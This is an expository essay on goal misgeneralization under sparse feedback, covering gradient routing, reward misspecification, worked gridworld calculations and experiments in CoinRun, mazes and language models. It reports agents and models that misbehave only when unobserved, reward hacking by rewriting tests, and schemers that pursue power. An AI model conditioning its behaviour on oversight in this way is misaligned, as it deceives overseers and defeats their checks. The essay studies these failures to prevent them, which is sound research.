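# Goal misgeneralization under sparse feedback, and whether localizing motivations reduces it

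## How an agent acquires a goal from feedback

Goal misgeneralization is an AI alignment failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. The problem is worst when developers can check only a small share of what a system does, because several goals may then fit the checked cases equally well.

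*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed confining different kinds of learning to known parts of a neural network during training, so that developers can later switch off the part that produces an unwanted behaviour. This is an alternative to the obvious remedy of checking more cases, or more varied ones. Judging the proposal requires knowing what training does to a network and which of several similar-looking failures the proposal is supposed to prevent.

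### Policies, episodes and updates

Cloud and colleagues tested their method on an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid. Two of the squares end the game: a diamond, which the developers want the agent to reach, and a ghost, which they want it to avoid. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west. An episode is one run of the game, which ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 steps.

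The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward is a number that the training program assigns to what happened, such as +1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

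Ronald Williams published one of the simplest ways of doing this in 1992, under the name REINFORCE, as O'Reilly's *REINFORCE*, a textbook chapter, recounts. The agent plays an episode with its current policy. The algorithm then changes the parameters by a rule that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives in this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

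The symbol θ stands for all the parameters, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, in situation s_t. G_t is the return, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the change. ∇_θ is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action rises as that parameter increases.

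A gradient update adds a number, which may be negative, to a parameter. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and chooses only between left and right, with the probability of left given by the standard logistic function of θ. At θ = 0, each direction has probability 0.5. The agent goes left and receives a return of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of left is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of left rises from 50% to about 51.2%. A return of −1 would have lowered the parameter by the same amount. Training a large network repeats this arithmetic for every parameter over a great many episodes.

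Most implementations first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return to expect from that situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, calls the difference the advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes a reward of zero informative. If the agent usually earns 0.8 from some position and earns 0 this time, the advantage is negative and the update makes its actions less probable. So developers who want an episode to have no effect on training have to leave it out of the update rather than give it a reward of zero.

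The update rule contains actions, probabilities and returns, but no term for a goal. Any goal the agent acquires is a by-product of which computations the updates strengthened. Turner (2022) concludes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the target square is the only red object in training, the updates favour reaching red objects and reaching the target equally. Turner's broader thesis, that agents trained this way will mostly not come to pursue reward itself, is more contested, but the point about red objects does not depend on it. A critic argues in *when is reward ever the optimization target* that the broader thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods, because a network can learn an inner learning algorithm.

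### Right skill, wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal treatment of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their definition, developers train an agent to maximize a reward function R (the "intended objective") and then put it in a different environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward under R there because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, R′ (the "behavioural objective").

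Suppose that throughout training on the grid, the diamond sits in the top right corner and the reward is accurate, giving +1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost. The agent learns to take the shortest path to that corner. When the developers then move the diamond, the agent still takes the shortest path to the corner, which is now empty. Here R is "reach the diamond" and R′ is "reach the corner". Langosco and colleagues produced the same result in the video game CoinRun. Their agent, trained on levels with the coin at the far right end, ran past coins placed elsewhere.

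The paper defines "appearing to optimize" by comparing how probable the agent's paths are under two accounts of its behavior. In the first, the agent pursues some reward function, and the probability is averaged over many candidate functions. In the second, the agent follows a mixture of policies, called devices, that optimize nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and the goal-pursuing account gives its paths the higher probability on average. Bayes' rule then indicates which candidate reward function R′ fits the paths best. Whether a policy meets this definition depends partly on the priors chosen over reward functions and devices.

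If the agent's capabilities fail on the same grid after the developers move the diamond, it bumps against the wall or circles until its 32 steps run out. Reward is low here too, but no sensible goal explains the behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner competently around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. A wrong goal is the more serious failure because the agent keeps its skills and uses them in ways that take it further from what its developers wanted.

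Low reward alone cannot show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or lacks skill. One practical test is to score the agent on the suspected wrong goal as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this in levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal required different behavior. The proxy played no part in training, yet policies that did badly on the intended goal still appeared skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

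Reward misspecification is a third problem, and it can occur without a new environment. Suppose the training program gives +1 for reaching either end square. An agent that walks to the ghost whenever the ghost is nearer has learned exactly what the reward favours, so the fault lies in the scoring used during training. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy regard some misspecification as normal, since reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. When misspecification leads a system to earn high reward in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by rewriting the test meant to check its code, the behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

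Shah and colleagues built this distinction into their definition. They require that the training feedback was correct but "underspecified", meaning that more than one goal was consistent with it. They also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which means roughly that a little further tuning would bring out the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues do not require this capability. Suppose the developers put the diamond behind a kind of door the agent has never met, and the agent goes to its old corner. Langosco and colleagues' definition can count this as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure if the agent could not quickly learn to open the door. The stricter definition seems better for judging remedies, because changing an agent's goal will not teach it to open the door.

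Real failures are not always so easy to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store even though OpenAI had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Its training may have contained mostly innocuous questions, so that it learned to be informative regardless of harm, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests sorting failures by their main cause, either incorrect rewards in training or the way the policy generalized from its rewards, but this helps only when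 one knows what the rewards were.

### Two kinds of sparse feedback

Feedback is sparse when developers can judge only some of an agent's episodes. In Cloud and colleagues' grid, whether the supervisor can see an end square's type is decided at random for each square, and the probability that it can is called the oversight level. If the agent finishes on a square outside oversight, the training program can detect only that it reached an end square, not which type. The developers must then decide what to do with that episode, and their choice determines which failure they risk.

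| How the episode ends | No signal when unchecked | Default signal when unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, under oversight | +1 | +1 |
| Ghost, under oversight | −1 | −1 |
| Either square, outside oversight | No update | +1 |
| Neither square reached | 0 | 0 |

Under the no-signal rule, every reward that reaches the policy is correct, but these rewards rule out few goals. The agent can observe which squares are under oversight, so in episodes that give a reward signal, "go to the diamond" earns the same as "go to the diamond, unless neither square is under oversight, in which case go to whichever is nearer". An agent that learns the second goal will visit ghosts when they are nearer and neither square is under oversight. This is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the agent learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

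An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every training example is labeled correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. The agent may learn to predict correctness or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training if the engineer made no mistakes there, but they give different predictions on code that deceives the engineer. The feedback in this example is sparse because the labels cover a limited range of situations.

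The default-signal rule produces the other problem, misspecification, because it wrongly gives +1 for a ghost outside oversight. At an oversight level of 10%, an agent that could not see which squares were under oversight would earn an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 for reaching a ghost, against 1 for a diamond, so the penalty would have little effect. The actual agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can collect the full +1 by visiting only ghosts outside it. An agent that does so has generalized correctly from a bad reward. To an observer, its behaviour looks the same as in the no-signal case, where the agent also behaves well under oversight and badly elsewhere.

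The difference between strict goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification matters for interpreting the evidence on gradient routing, although both can often reasonably be described as an agent "exploiting gaps in oversight". When Cloud and colleagues trained their agent with gradient routing, the reward was +1 for reaching either square, even under oversight. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to post-training, the stage that refines an already trained language model. It also starts from a reward that favours an unwanted behaviour, and adds a monitor, a classifier that flags the behaviour but systematically misses some of it. Both studies therefore test the method on misspecified rewards. If it works there, that is some reason to expect it to help with strict goal misgeneralization, since in both cases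 an unwanted disposition has developed where nobody could check, but it is not direct evidence that it does.

### Labels and what they act on

Cloud and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labels for an episode. Cursory labels, such as "the agent reached an end square" or "the answer to the maths problem was right", exist for every episode but may omit what matters. Comprehensive labels, such as "the agent reached the ghost" or "the reasoning behind the answer was sound", determine the true reward. Feedback is sparse when every episode has cursory labels but few have comprehensive ones.

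A developer can use a comprehensive label for behavioural or mechanistic supervision. Behavioural supervision scores what the agent did, for example by deducting a point for an observed ghost. Mechanistic supervision uses the label to influence where in the network something is learned. Gradient routing does this by using the label "this was a ghost" to determine which parameters the update may alter, without changing the reward. Ward and colleagues use their monitor this way. Since a flag does not lower the reward, a policy gains no advantage in training from misbehaving in ways the monitor cannot detect.

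Developers usually want to confine a motivation rather than a skill. Cloud and colleagues define a capability as processing that is necessary for a given behaviour. For example, to walk to a red tile, a network has to detect the tile and compute a path. A disposition is other processing that determines what the network does, such as a component that takes the paths to a red tile and a blue tile and gives high probability to the steps toward red. "Motivation" here means a disposition in this sense, which is part of the network's computation and doesn't imply feelings or experience.

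Other writers use "motivation" more loosely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls something a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome, and states that this is only a model of inputs and outputs, with no claim about mechanisms inside the network. That definition is enough for forecasting what an AI system will do, but switching a motivation off requires some identifiable processing to switch off. Observing trained behaviour will not always reveal that processing because, as the follow-up essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, very different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training and differ only in deployment.

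## Why missing feedback leaves the goal undetermined

The argument that sparse feedback leaves a goal undetermined has four premises: many goals fit the same feedback, feedback constrains behaviour only where developers give it, whether they give it depends on the situation, and an agent can often tell in which situations they give it.

### The argument step by step

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes the claim that many goals fit the same feedback. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every situation the developers train on. Suppose that in some other situation, every optimal policy for the wrong goal does very poorly by the intended one. Then a training method that could return any agent that is optimal in training could return one that pursues the wrong goal in that other situation. This follows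 almost directly from the definitions, and it shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

Training can leave the goal undetermined even when the two goals are only nearly tied. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers training in which the goals call for different behaviour in only a small share α of situations, where the reward correctly favours the intended goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations, and so at most α on average. Training usually stops a little short of the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with an agent that has the wrong goal. For example, if the diamond is away from its usual corner in one grid out of a thousand, always walking to the corner lowers average return by at most 0.001.

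The remedy proposed there is to keep training on the situations with the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best achievable return. An agent that ignores the diamond would then see more and more grids in which the diamond has moved. But the method needs a reliable reward in those grids, and developers lack one when feedback is sparse.

Feedback acts directly only on the episodes that receive it. Behaviour in other situations also changes because the same parameters produce it, but how it changes depends on how the network generalizes. Training doesn't take into account how the developers would have judged those other situations.

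If developers checked a random tenth of all episodes, the checked ones would resemble the rest, and the gaps would mainly slow learning. In practice, long or technical work is harder to check, so it is checked less often. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. An agent's own behaviour can cause this in Cloud and colleagues' grid. Squares are placed under oversight at random, so while the agent is still wandering randomly, checked and unchecked episodes end at ghosts equally often. Once it has learned to avoid only the ghosts under oversight, every checked episode ends at a diamond, and the supervisor's records show no failures even though the agent still reaches unchecked ghosts.

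An agent can behave differently when unchecked only if something in its input distinguishes checked from unchecked situations. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with a language model. They rewarded it for following a company rule and trained it only on monitored episodes, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earned the same reward. Across three environments, the average gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance ranged from 1% to 18% before this training and from 43% to 95% afterwards.

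Reinforcement learning alone did not cause this. The researchers had first given the model several traits that put it at odds with the rule, and a control model without those traits mostly did not develop the gap. The effect also did not appear in one of the other model families they tried. But the reward contained no error, so the result still counts as goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. The feedback did not distinguish between the two policies, and what the model had learned earlier determined which one it adopted.

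### A ghost two steps away

To see how much difference the cue makes, suppose the agent stands two steps from a ghost and five from the diamond. Under the default-signal rule, the agent earns +1 for any finish except reaching a ghost under oversight, which earns −1. Cloud and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.97² ≈ 0.941 after two steps and 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859 after five.

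Take first an agent that can see whether the ghost's square is under oversight. If it is, the ghost is worth −0.941 and the agent does better at the diamond. If it is not, the ghost is worth 0.941, which beats 0.859. The oversight level p appears in neither comparison. It determines only how often the agent finds the ghost unobserved, so the average return of this policy is

$$(1-p)\,0.97^2 + p\,0.97^5 \approx 0.859 + 0.082\,(1-p)$$

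This is more than the 0.859 from always going to the diamond, at every oversight level below 100%.

An agent that cannot see the flag has to treat all ghosts alike. Going to the ghost earns it an average of

$$(1-p)\,0.97^2 - p\,0.97^2 = (1-2p)\,0.97^2$$

It prefers the ghost only if this exceeds 0.97⁵. Dividing both sides by 0.97² gives 1 − 2p > 0.97³, or

$$p < \frac{1-0.97^3}{2} \approx 0.044$$

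Above an oversight level of about 4.4%, then, the diamond is the better choice for an agent that cannot see the flag. At 10% oversight the possible policies compare as follows, with "true return" counting every ghost as −1:

| Policy | Average return in training | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the diamond | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| The ghost if unobserved, otherwise the diamond | 0.933 | −0.761 |
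| Always the ghost | 0.753 | −0.941 |

If the ghost is k steps nearer than the diamond, the threshold is (1 − 0.97^k)/2. On a five-by-five grid the difference can't exceed seven steps, so the threshold is at most about 9.6%. With 10% oversight, then, an optimal agent that could not see the flags would choose the diamond in every layout, while one that could see them would still take nearer, unobserved ghosts even with 99% oversight. Cloud and colleagues' agent did learn to take nearer, unobserved ghosts when they trained it with this reward.

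Under the no-signal rule, taking unobserved ghosts would have no such advantage and would merely tie with the intended policy.

### Whether any reward function would do

Cloud and colleagues state that no reward function can specify the behaviour they want. Their claim is about reward functions that the supervisor can compute, which in their set-up must be functions of one of four labels: "not reached", "reached something", "reached diamond" and "reached ghost". It is false of reward functions in general, since +1 for reaching the diamond and −1 for reaching the ghost specifies the behaviour, and they use that reward to score their finished agents.

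With that restriction, the claim follows from a symmetry argument. If neither end square of a grid is under oversight, swapping the diamond and the ghost changes neither the label each path ends with nor the number of steps it takes. Each path therefore earns the same return as before, whatever numbers the developers assign to the four labels, so the best path cannot depend on which square holds the diamond.

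The difficulty arises because the agent's input includes the whole grid, while the supervisor learns only that the agent reached something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines training with the same restriction, so the objective may depend only on what developers observe. For example, developers who have only temperature, rainfall and wind readings cannot directly score a system's answer about whether the sun was shining.

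Developers could try to fill in the missing rewards by training a reward model, a second network that predicts the reward, on the checked episodes and using it to score the others. If the reward model receives only the supervisor's label, it has to give every episode labeled "reached something" the same score, which doesn't help. If it receives the full grid, it can learn from checked episodes what a ghost looks like and recognize one in an unchecked episode. The impossibility claim would then no longer apply, because the reward model would use information that Cloud and colleagues' rewards do not. Allowing this seems reasonable, since the training program already feeds the full grid to the agent.

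The reward model would still have to generalize. Every ghost in its training data was under oversight, so "ghosts are bad" and "ghosts under oversight are bad" fit the data equally well. On the grid, developers can remove this ambiguity by leaving the flags out of the reward model's input. Ghosts under oversight then look the same as other ghosts, because chance alone decides which squares are under oversight.

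Outside the grid, the unchecked cases are often the ones people find hardest to judge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if agents are trained on an evaluator's judgements, and the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will reproduce those judgements instead of reporting what it believes to be true. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. A reward model can have the same problem because it also learns from an evaluator's judgements. Using one moves the question of generalization from the agent to the reward model, where developers have more control over the inputs, but doesn't remove the question.

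### What decides between goals that fit

The theorem about evaluators who make no mistakes in training applies to training methods that do not favour any agent over an equally capable one. Real methods have an inductive bias, meaning they tend to find some solutions sooner than others that fit the data equally well. The harm from missing feedback depends largely on which goals this bias favours.

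*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* attributes an AI system's motivations to how strongly training reinforces each one through the behaviour it produces, and to a prior, which covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. Three kinds of motivation get the most reinforcement in its basic model. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or some other close cause of keeping their influence over the deployed system. Schemers pursue a later outcome, such as long-term power, and earn reward to get it. Kludges combine narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour.

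In the worked example, a drive to collect whatever gives the most reward would score 0.933 at 10% oversight, as would an ad hoc combination of "avoid ghosts under oversight" and "otherwise go to the nearest end square". The intended goal scores 0.859, so the prior has to favor it enough to offset the difference. If unchecked episodes produce no update, the intended goal scores the same as the alternatives, and only the prior determines which one is learned.

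Simplicity may be part of that prior. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post that came out of a summer-school discussion, suggests that simpler goals constrain fewer of a network's parameters, which makes training more likely to find them. For example, if a network has three parameters and a goal requires a particular value for only one, the networks that pursue that goal form a surface. If the goal requires particular values for two, they form only a line, which training is less likely to hit. The post presents this as a guess, without experiments.

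On this view, "go to the diamond" should be more likely than "go to the diamond unless nobody can see", which needs all the same processing plus a test of the flags. But in CoinRun, simplicity favours the wrong goal, because "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". *The behavioral selection model* points out that reward-seeking and scheming may be simple too, since one general drive can cover every context. It also notes that a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if one counts possible motivations. But reasoning about how to get selected takes time, it adds, and training may favour networks that skip it.

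A commenter on the 2022 post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since found good evidence that order matters. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second target. They then tested 108 agents on 276 different pairs of objects, giving each agent a choice between the two objects in each pair. The agents' choices were surprisingly coherent. A single score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

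Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature much less. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict preferences fairly well from the training sequence by simulating how a handful of hidden variables would change under the same rewards.

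If this carries over to sparse feedback, an agent that first learns that any finish earns a reward might keep acting on that lesson when the penalties for ghosts start to matter. Starting with fully checked episodes might protect the intended goal in the same way. Brown and Young tested neither idea, and results from small networks in mazes may not transfer to language models.

Training can also reinforce only the behavior an agent tries. An agent that never steps on an unobserved ghost never finds out that doing so earns reward. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current language models probably finish training without learning certain reward hacks because they never came across them.

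Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that the same may hold for motivations. They define a motivation as a high-level feature, fairly stable across tasks, of the character a language model portrays. Reward constrains motivations even less than it constrains actions, so training reinforces whichever motivation was behind a rewarded action. They cite a finding that training on correct outcomes can still increase reward hacking if the model's written reasoning contains thoughts about exploits. Developers might therefore influence motivations, for example through the wording of training prompts, without making high reward harder to reach.

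Riché and colleagues acknowledge that none of the evidence they cite cleanly separates the effect of a motive from the effect of the actions that came with it. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to describe its intentions as good while something else drives its behaviour.

The case that all these influences favour the intended goal is strongest for language models. According to the "persona selection model" proposed by the AI company Anthropic, a language model is like an author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If a cooperative assistant is available before reinforcement learning starts, training may only need to preserve it. Making behaviour depend on oversight takes additional processing, which brings no extra reward when unchecked episodes produce no update. Consistent with this, the control model of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues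 mostly did not learn to make its compliance depend on whether it was monitored.

However, a capable model may still learn to detect oversight, because reading its surroundings is useful for other tasks. Pretraining is likely to matter less as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also think ordinary training could plausibly produce the traits that decided the outcome of their main experiment. The main cause may also lie outside all of these theories. The follow-up essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI system's own reflection, which might be the dominant influence on its motivations.

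It seems reasonable to hope that inductive bias will favour the intended goal when unchecked episodes carry no signal. That hope is much less reasonable when they carry a default reward, because training then reinforces an exception to the intended goal in those episodes.

### Hiding the cue or penalizing its use

If misbehaviour depends on a cue, developers could try to remove the cue. On the grid, they could delete the oversight flags from the agent's input and also leave unchecked finishes out of training. The agent could then no longer treat checked squares differently, so its checked finishes would be a random sample of all its finishes, and the correct rewards from that sample would apply to the rest. Learning would be slower, but the possible goals would no longer be tied.

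Hiding the flags helps less if unchecked finishes still earn +1. With the ghost one step nearer than the diamond, the threshold from the worked example is 1.5%, so at 1% oversight even an agent that cannot see the flags does best by taking every ghost that is nearer than the diamond. A larger penalty would fix this. If the penalty for reaching a ghost under oversight is m instead of 1, reaching a ghost earns (1 − p) − pm on average, before discounting. At 1% oversight, a penalty of 19 is enough to make the diamond the better choice in every layout on the grid. However, no penalty would stop an agent that can see the flags from taking unobserved ghosts.

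Hiding the cue is difficult because there is usually more than one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that when an AI system's behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested, and its policy is sufficiently flexible, no finite set of behavioural tests can separate an aligned system from one that complies only when the signal is present. The signal can be imperfect, such as a pattern in the wording of the prompts or a difference in the mix of inputs. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when it received explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently without them. This shows that such a policy is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

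The theorem is about testing, but training feedback has the same weakness, because an agent can use any of these signals to predict whether a reward will follow. If developers leave some tasks unchecked because those tasks are difficult, the difficulty itself is such a signal, and developers cannot hide it without hiding the task.

A second reply leaves the cue in place and penalizes the agent for using it. The training objective becomes

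$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\, I(A;F)$$

Here A is the agent's choice, F is the oversight flag and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I(A;F) is the mutual information between A and F, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the worked example at 10% oversight, an agent that takes only unobserved ghosts has a mutual information of about 0.47 bits, because its choice of square shows whether the ghost was under oversight. An agent that always goes to the diamond has a mutual information of zero, because its choice is independent of the flag.

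In larger problems, developers have to estimate this quantity. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a way to do so, designed to stop an agent's actions from leaking private information. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to predict the private variable from the agent's actions and observations. The training algorithm uses these predictions to penalize the policy for leaking information, and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. For sparse feedback, the private variable would be whether the developers checked the episode. This method covers more than hiding a flag does, since any cue the agent uses to behave differently in checked episodes may help the discriminator.

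Low mutual information does not guarantee the right goal, however, because an agent that always goes to the ghost also scores zero. If the penalty is strong enough to make the agent ignore the flag entirely, the agent faces the same choice as one that cannot see the flag. In the worked example, it still prefers the ghost when oversight is below 4.4%. The estimate of mutual information can also be wrong, because a discriminator that predicts poorly may be too weak to detect the dependence. Training might then teach the agent to condition on oversight in ways the discriminator misses.

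The penalty also assumes that good behaviour looks the same whether or not anyone checks. This holds on the grid, where the flags are assigned at random, but not if checked and unchecked tasks differ in kind. For example, a coding agent should work differently on a short exercise with automatic tests than on a long redesign without them, so penalizing that difference would discourage good work as well as bad.

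## Experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal

Several groups have used agents in video games and mazes to test whether a few correct rewards in the right situations are enough to determine an agent's goal. If they are, sparse feedback is a smaller problem than it could be in theory. In these experiments, the researchers always give correct rewards and control how often the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour.

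### How many random coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in CoinRun, which belongs to Procgen, a collection of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent sees only the screen's pixels. It starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents with the coin anywhere an agent could reach.

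They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. They counted it as a failure when an agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end of the level. An agent that doesn't pursue coins will still run into some by accident, so the researchers worked out how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further.

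Training corrected most of the problem even though an agent that ignored every misplaced coin would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. But the reward was correct in every level with a misplaced coin, so training included about 2,000 levels with comprehensive labels.

Even the agents that never saw a misplaced coin in training missed coins less often than in the invisible-coin baseline, so they may have given the coin a little weight. Shah and colleagues found almost no such effect when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, as their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also varied the range of coin positions rather than the share of unusual levels. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, so training did not have to cover every coin position.

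### Mazes, colours and keys

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment were slower to give up the wrong goal. In training, a mouse always found its cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

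In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so the agent couldn't succeed by learning to go to a fixed position. At test time, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues reported that it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which means it had learned more about colour than about shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more. Both teams trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on pixel input. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on details of the objects and the training, so developers probably can't rely on a general rule to predict it.

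The third game had keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and nearly always worth collecting. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

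Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests, which made them an easier target to learn. Sparse rewards fail to rule out rival goals, and if this explanation is right, they also favour whichever rival has more frequent signs of progress.

### Signals the agents saw but did not use

An agent can receive all the information it needs to identify the intended goal and still learn another one. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned nothing. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The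 training rewards had distinguished apples from shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would have done well enough in 25 steps. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres had even more information, because its input included its most recent reward. It could in principle have detected that its new partner was leading it to the wrong spheres.

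Other researchers had built this agent to learn from watching others, and had not designed it to fail. Its training partner sometimes disappeared partway through but always knew the right order, so the agent never had reason to doubt the partner during training. Feedback after deployment will not help an agent much if it has never learned to change course in response. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

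Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asked the user for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluated it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables, but the ten examples were also consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question first.

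### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested much smaller shares of disambiguating levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, in three simplified mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, a version of keys and chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the disambiguating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

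Ordinary training samples levels at their natural rate. To learn the intended goal this way, agents needed about 10% of levels to be disambiguating in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish maze.

| Experiment | What separated the goals in training | Amount needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin placed at random | 2% of levels prevented most failures |
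| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin placed near the end of the level | Last 20% of the level |
| Corner maze, *Minimax Regret* | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% of levels |
| Dish maze, *Minimax Regret* | Cheese away from the dish | About 1% of levels |
| Keys and chests, *Minimax Regret* | More keys than chests | About 10% of levels |

The amounts differ by a factor of ten between similar-looking mazes, so none of them is a reliable estimate of how much checking a language model would need.

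The proposed remedy gives the agent more practice on levels where it has high regret. The simpler of two methods keeps a store of levels, replays those with the highest estimated regret and replaces the others with newly sampled ones. The other method, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a useful level after finding only one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true best return with a program that solves each maze. This calculation would not be possible in most real tasks.

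In the corner maze, every version of the remedy prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were disambiguating, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was disambiguating. It could also work when none of the original training levels were disambiguating, if its edits could create some that were.

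With the cruder estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best return was too low. As a result, the agent appeared to be doing well already in the levels where it had the most to learn.

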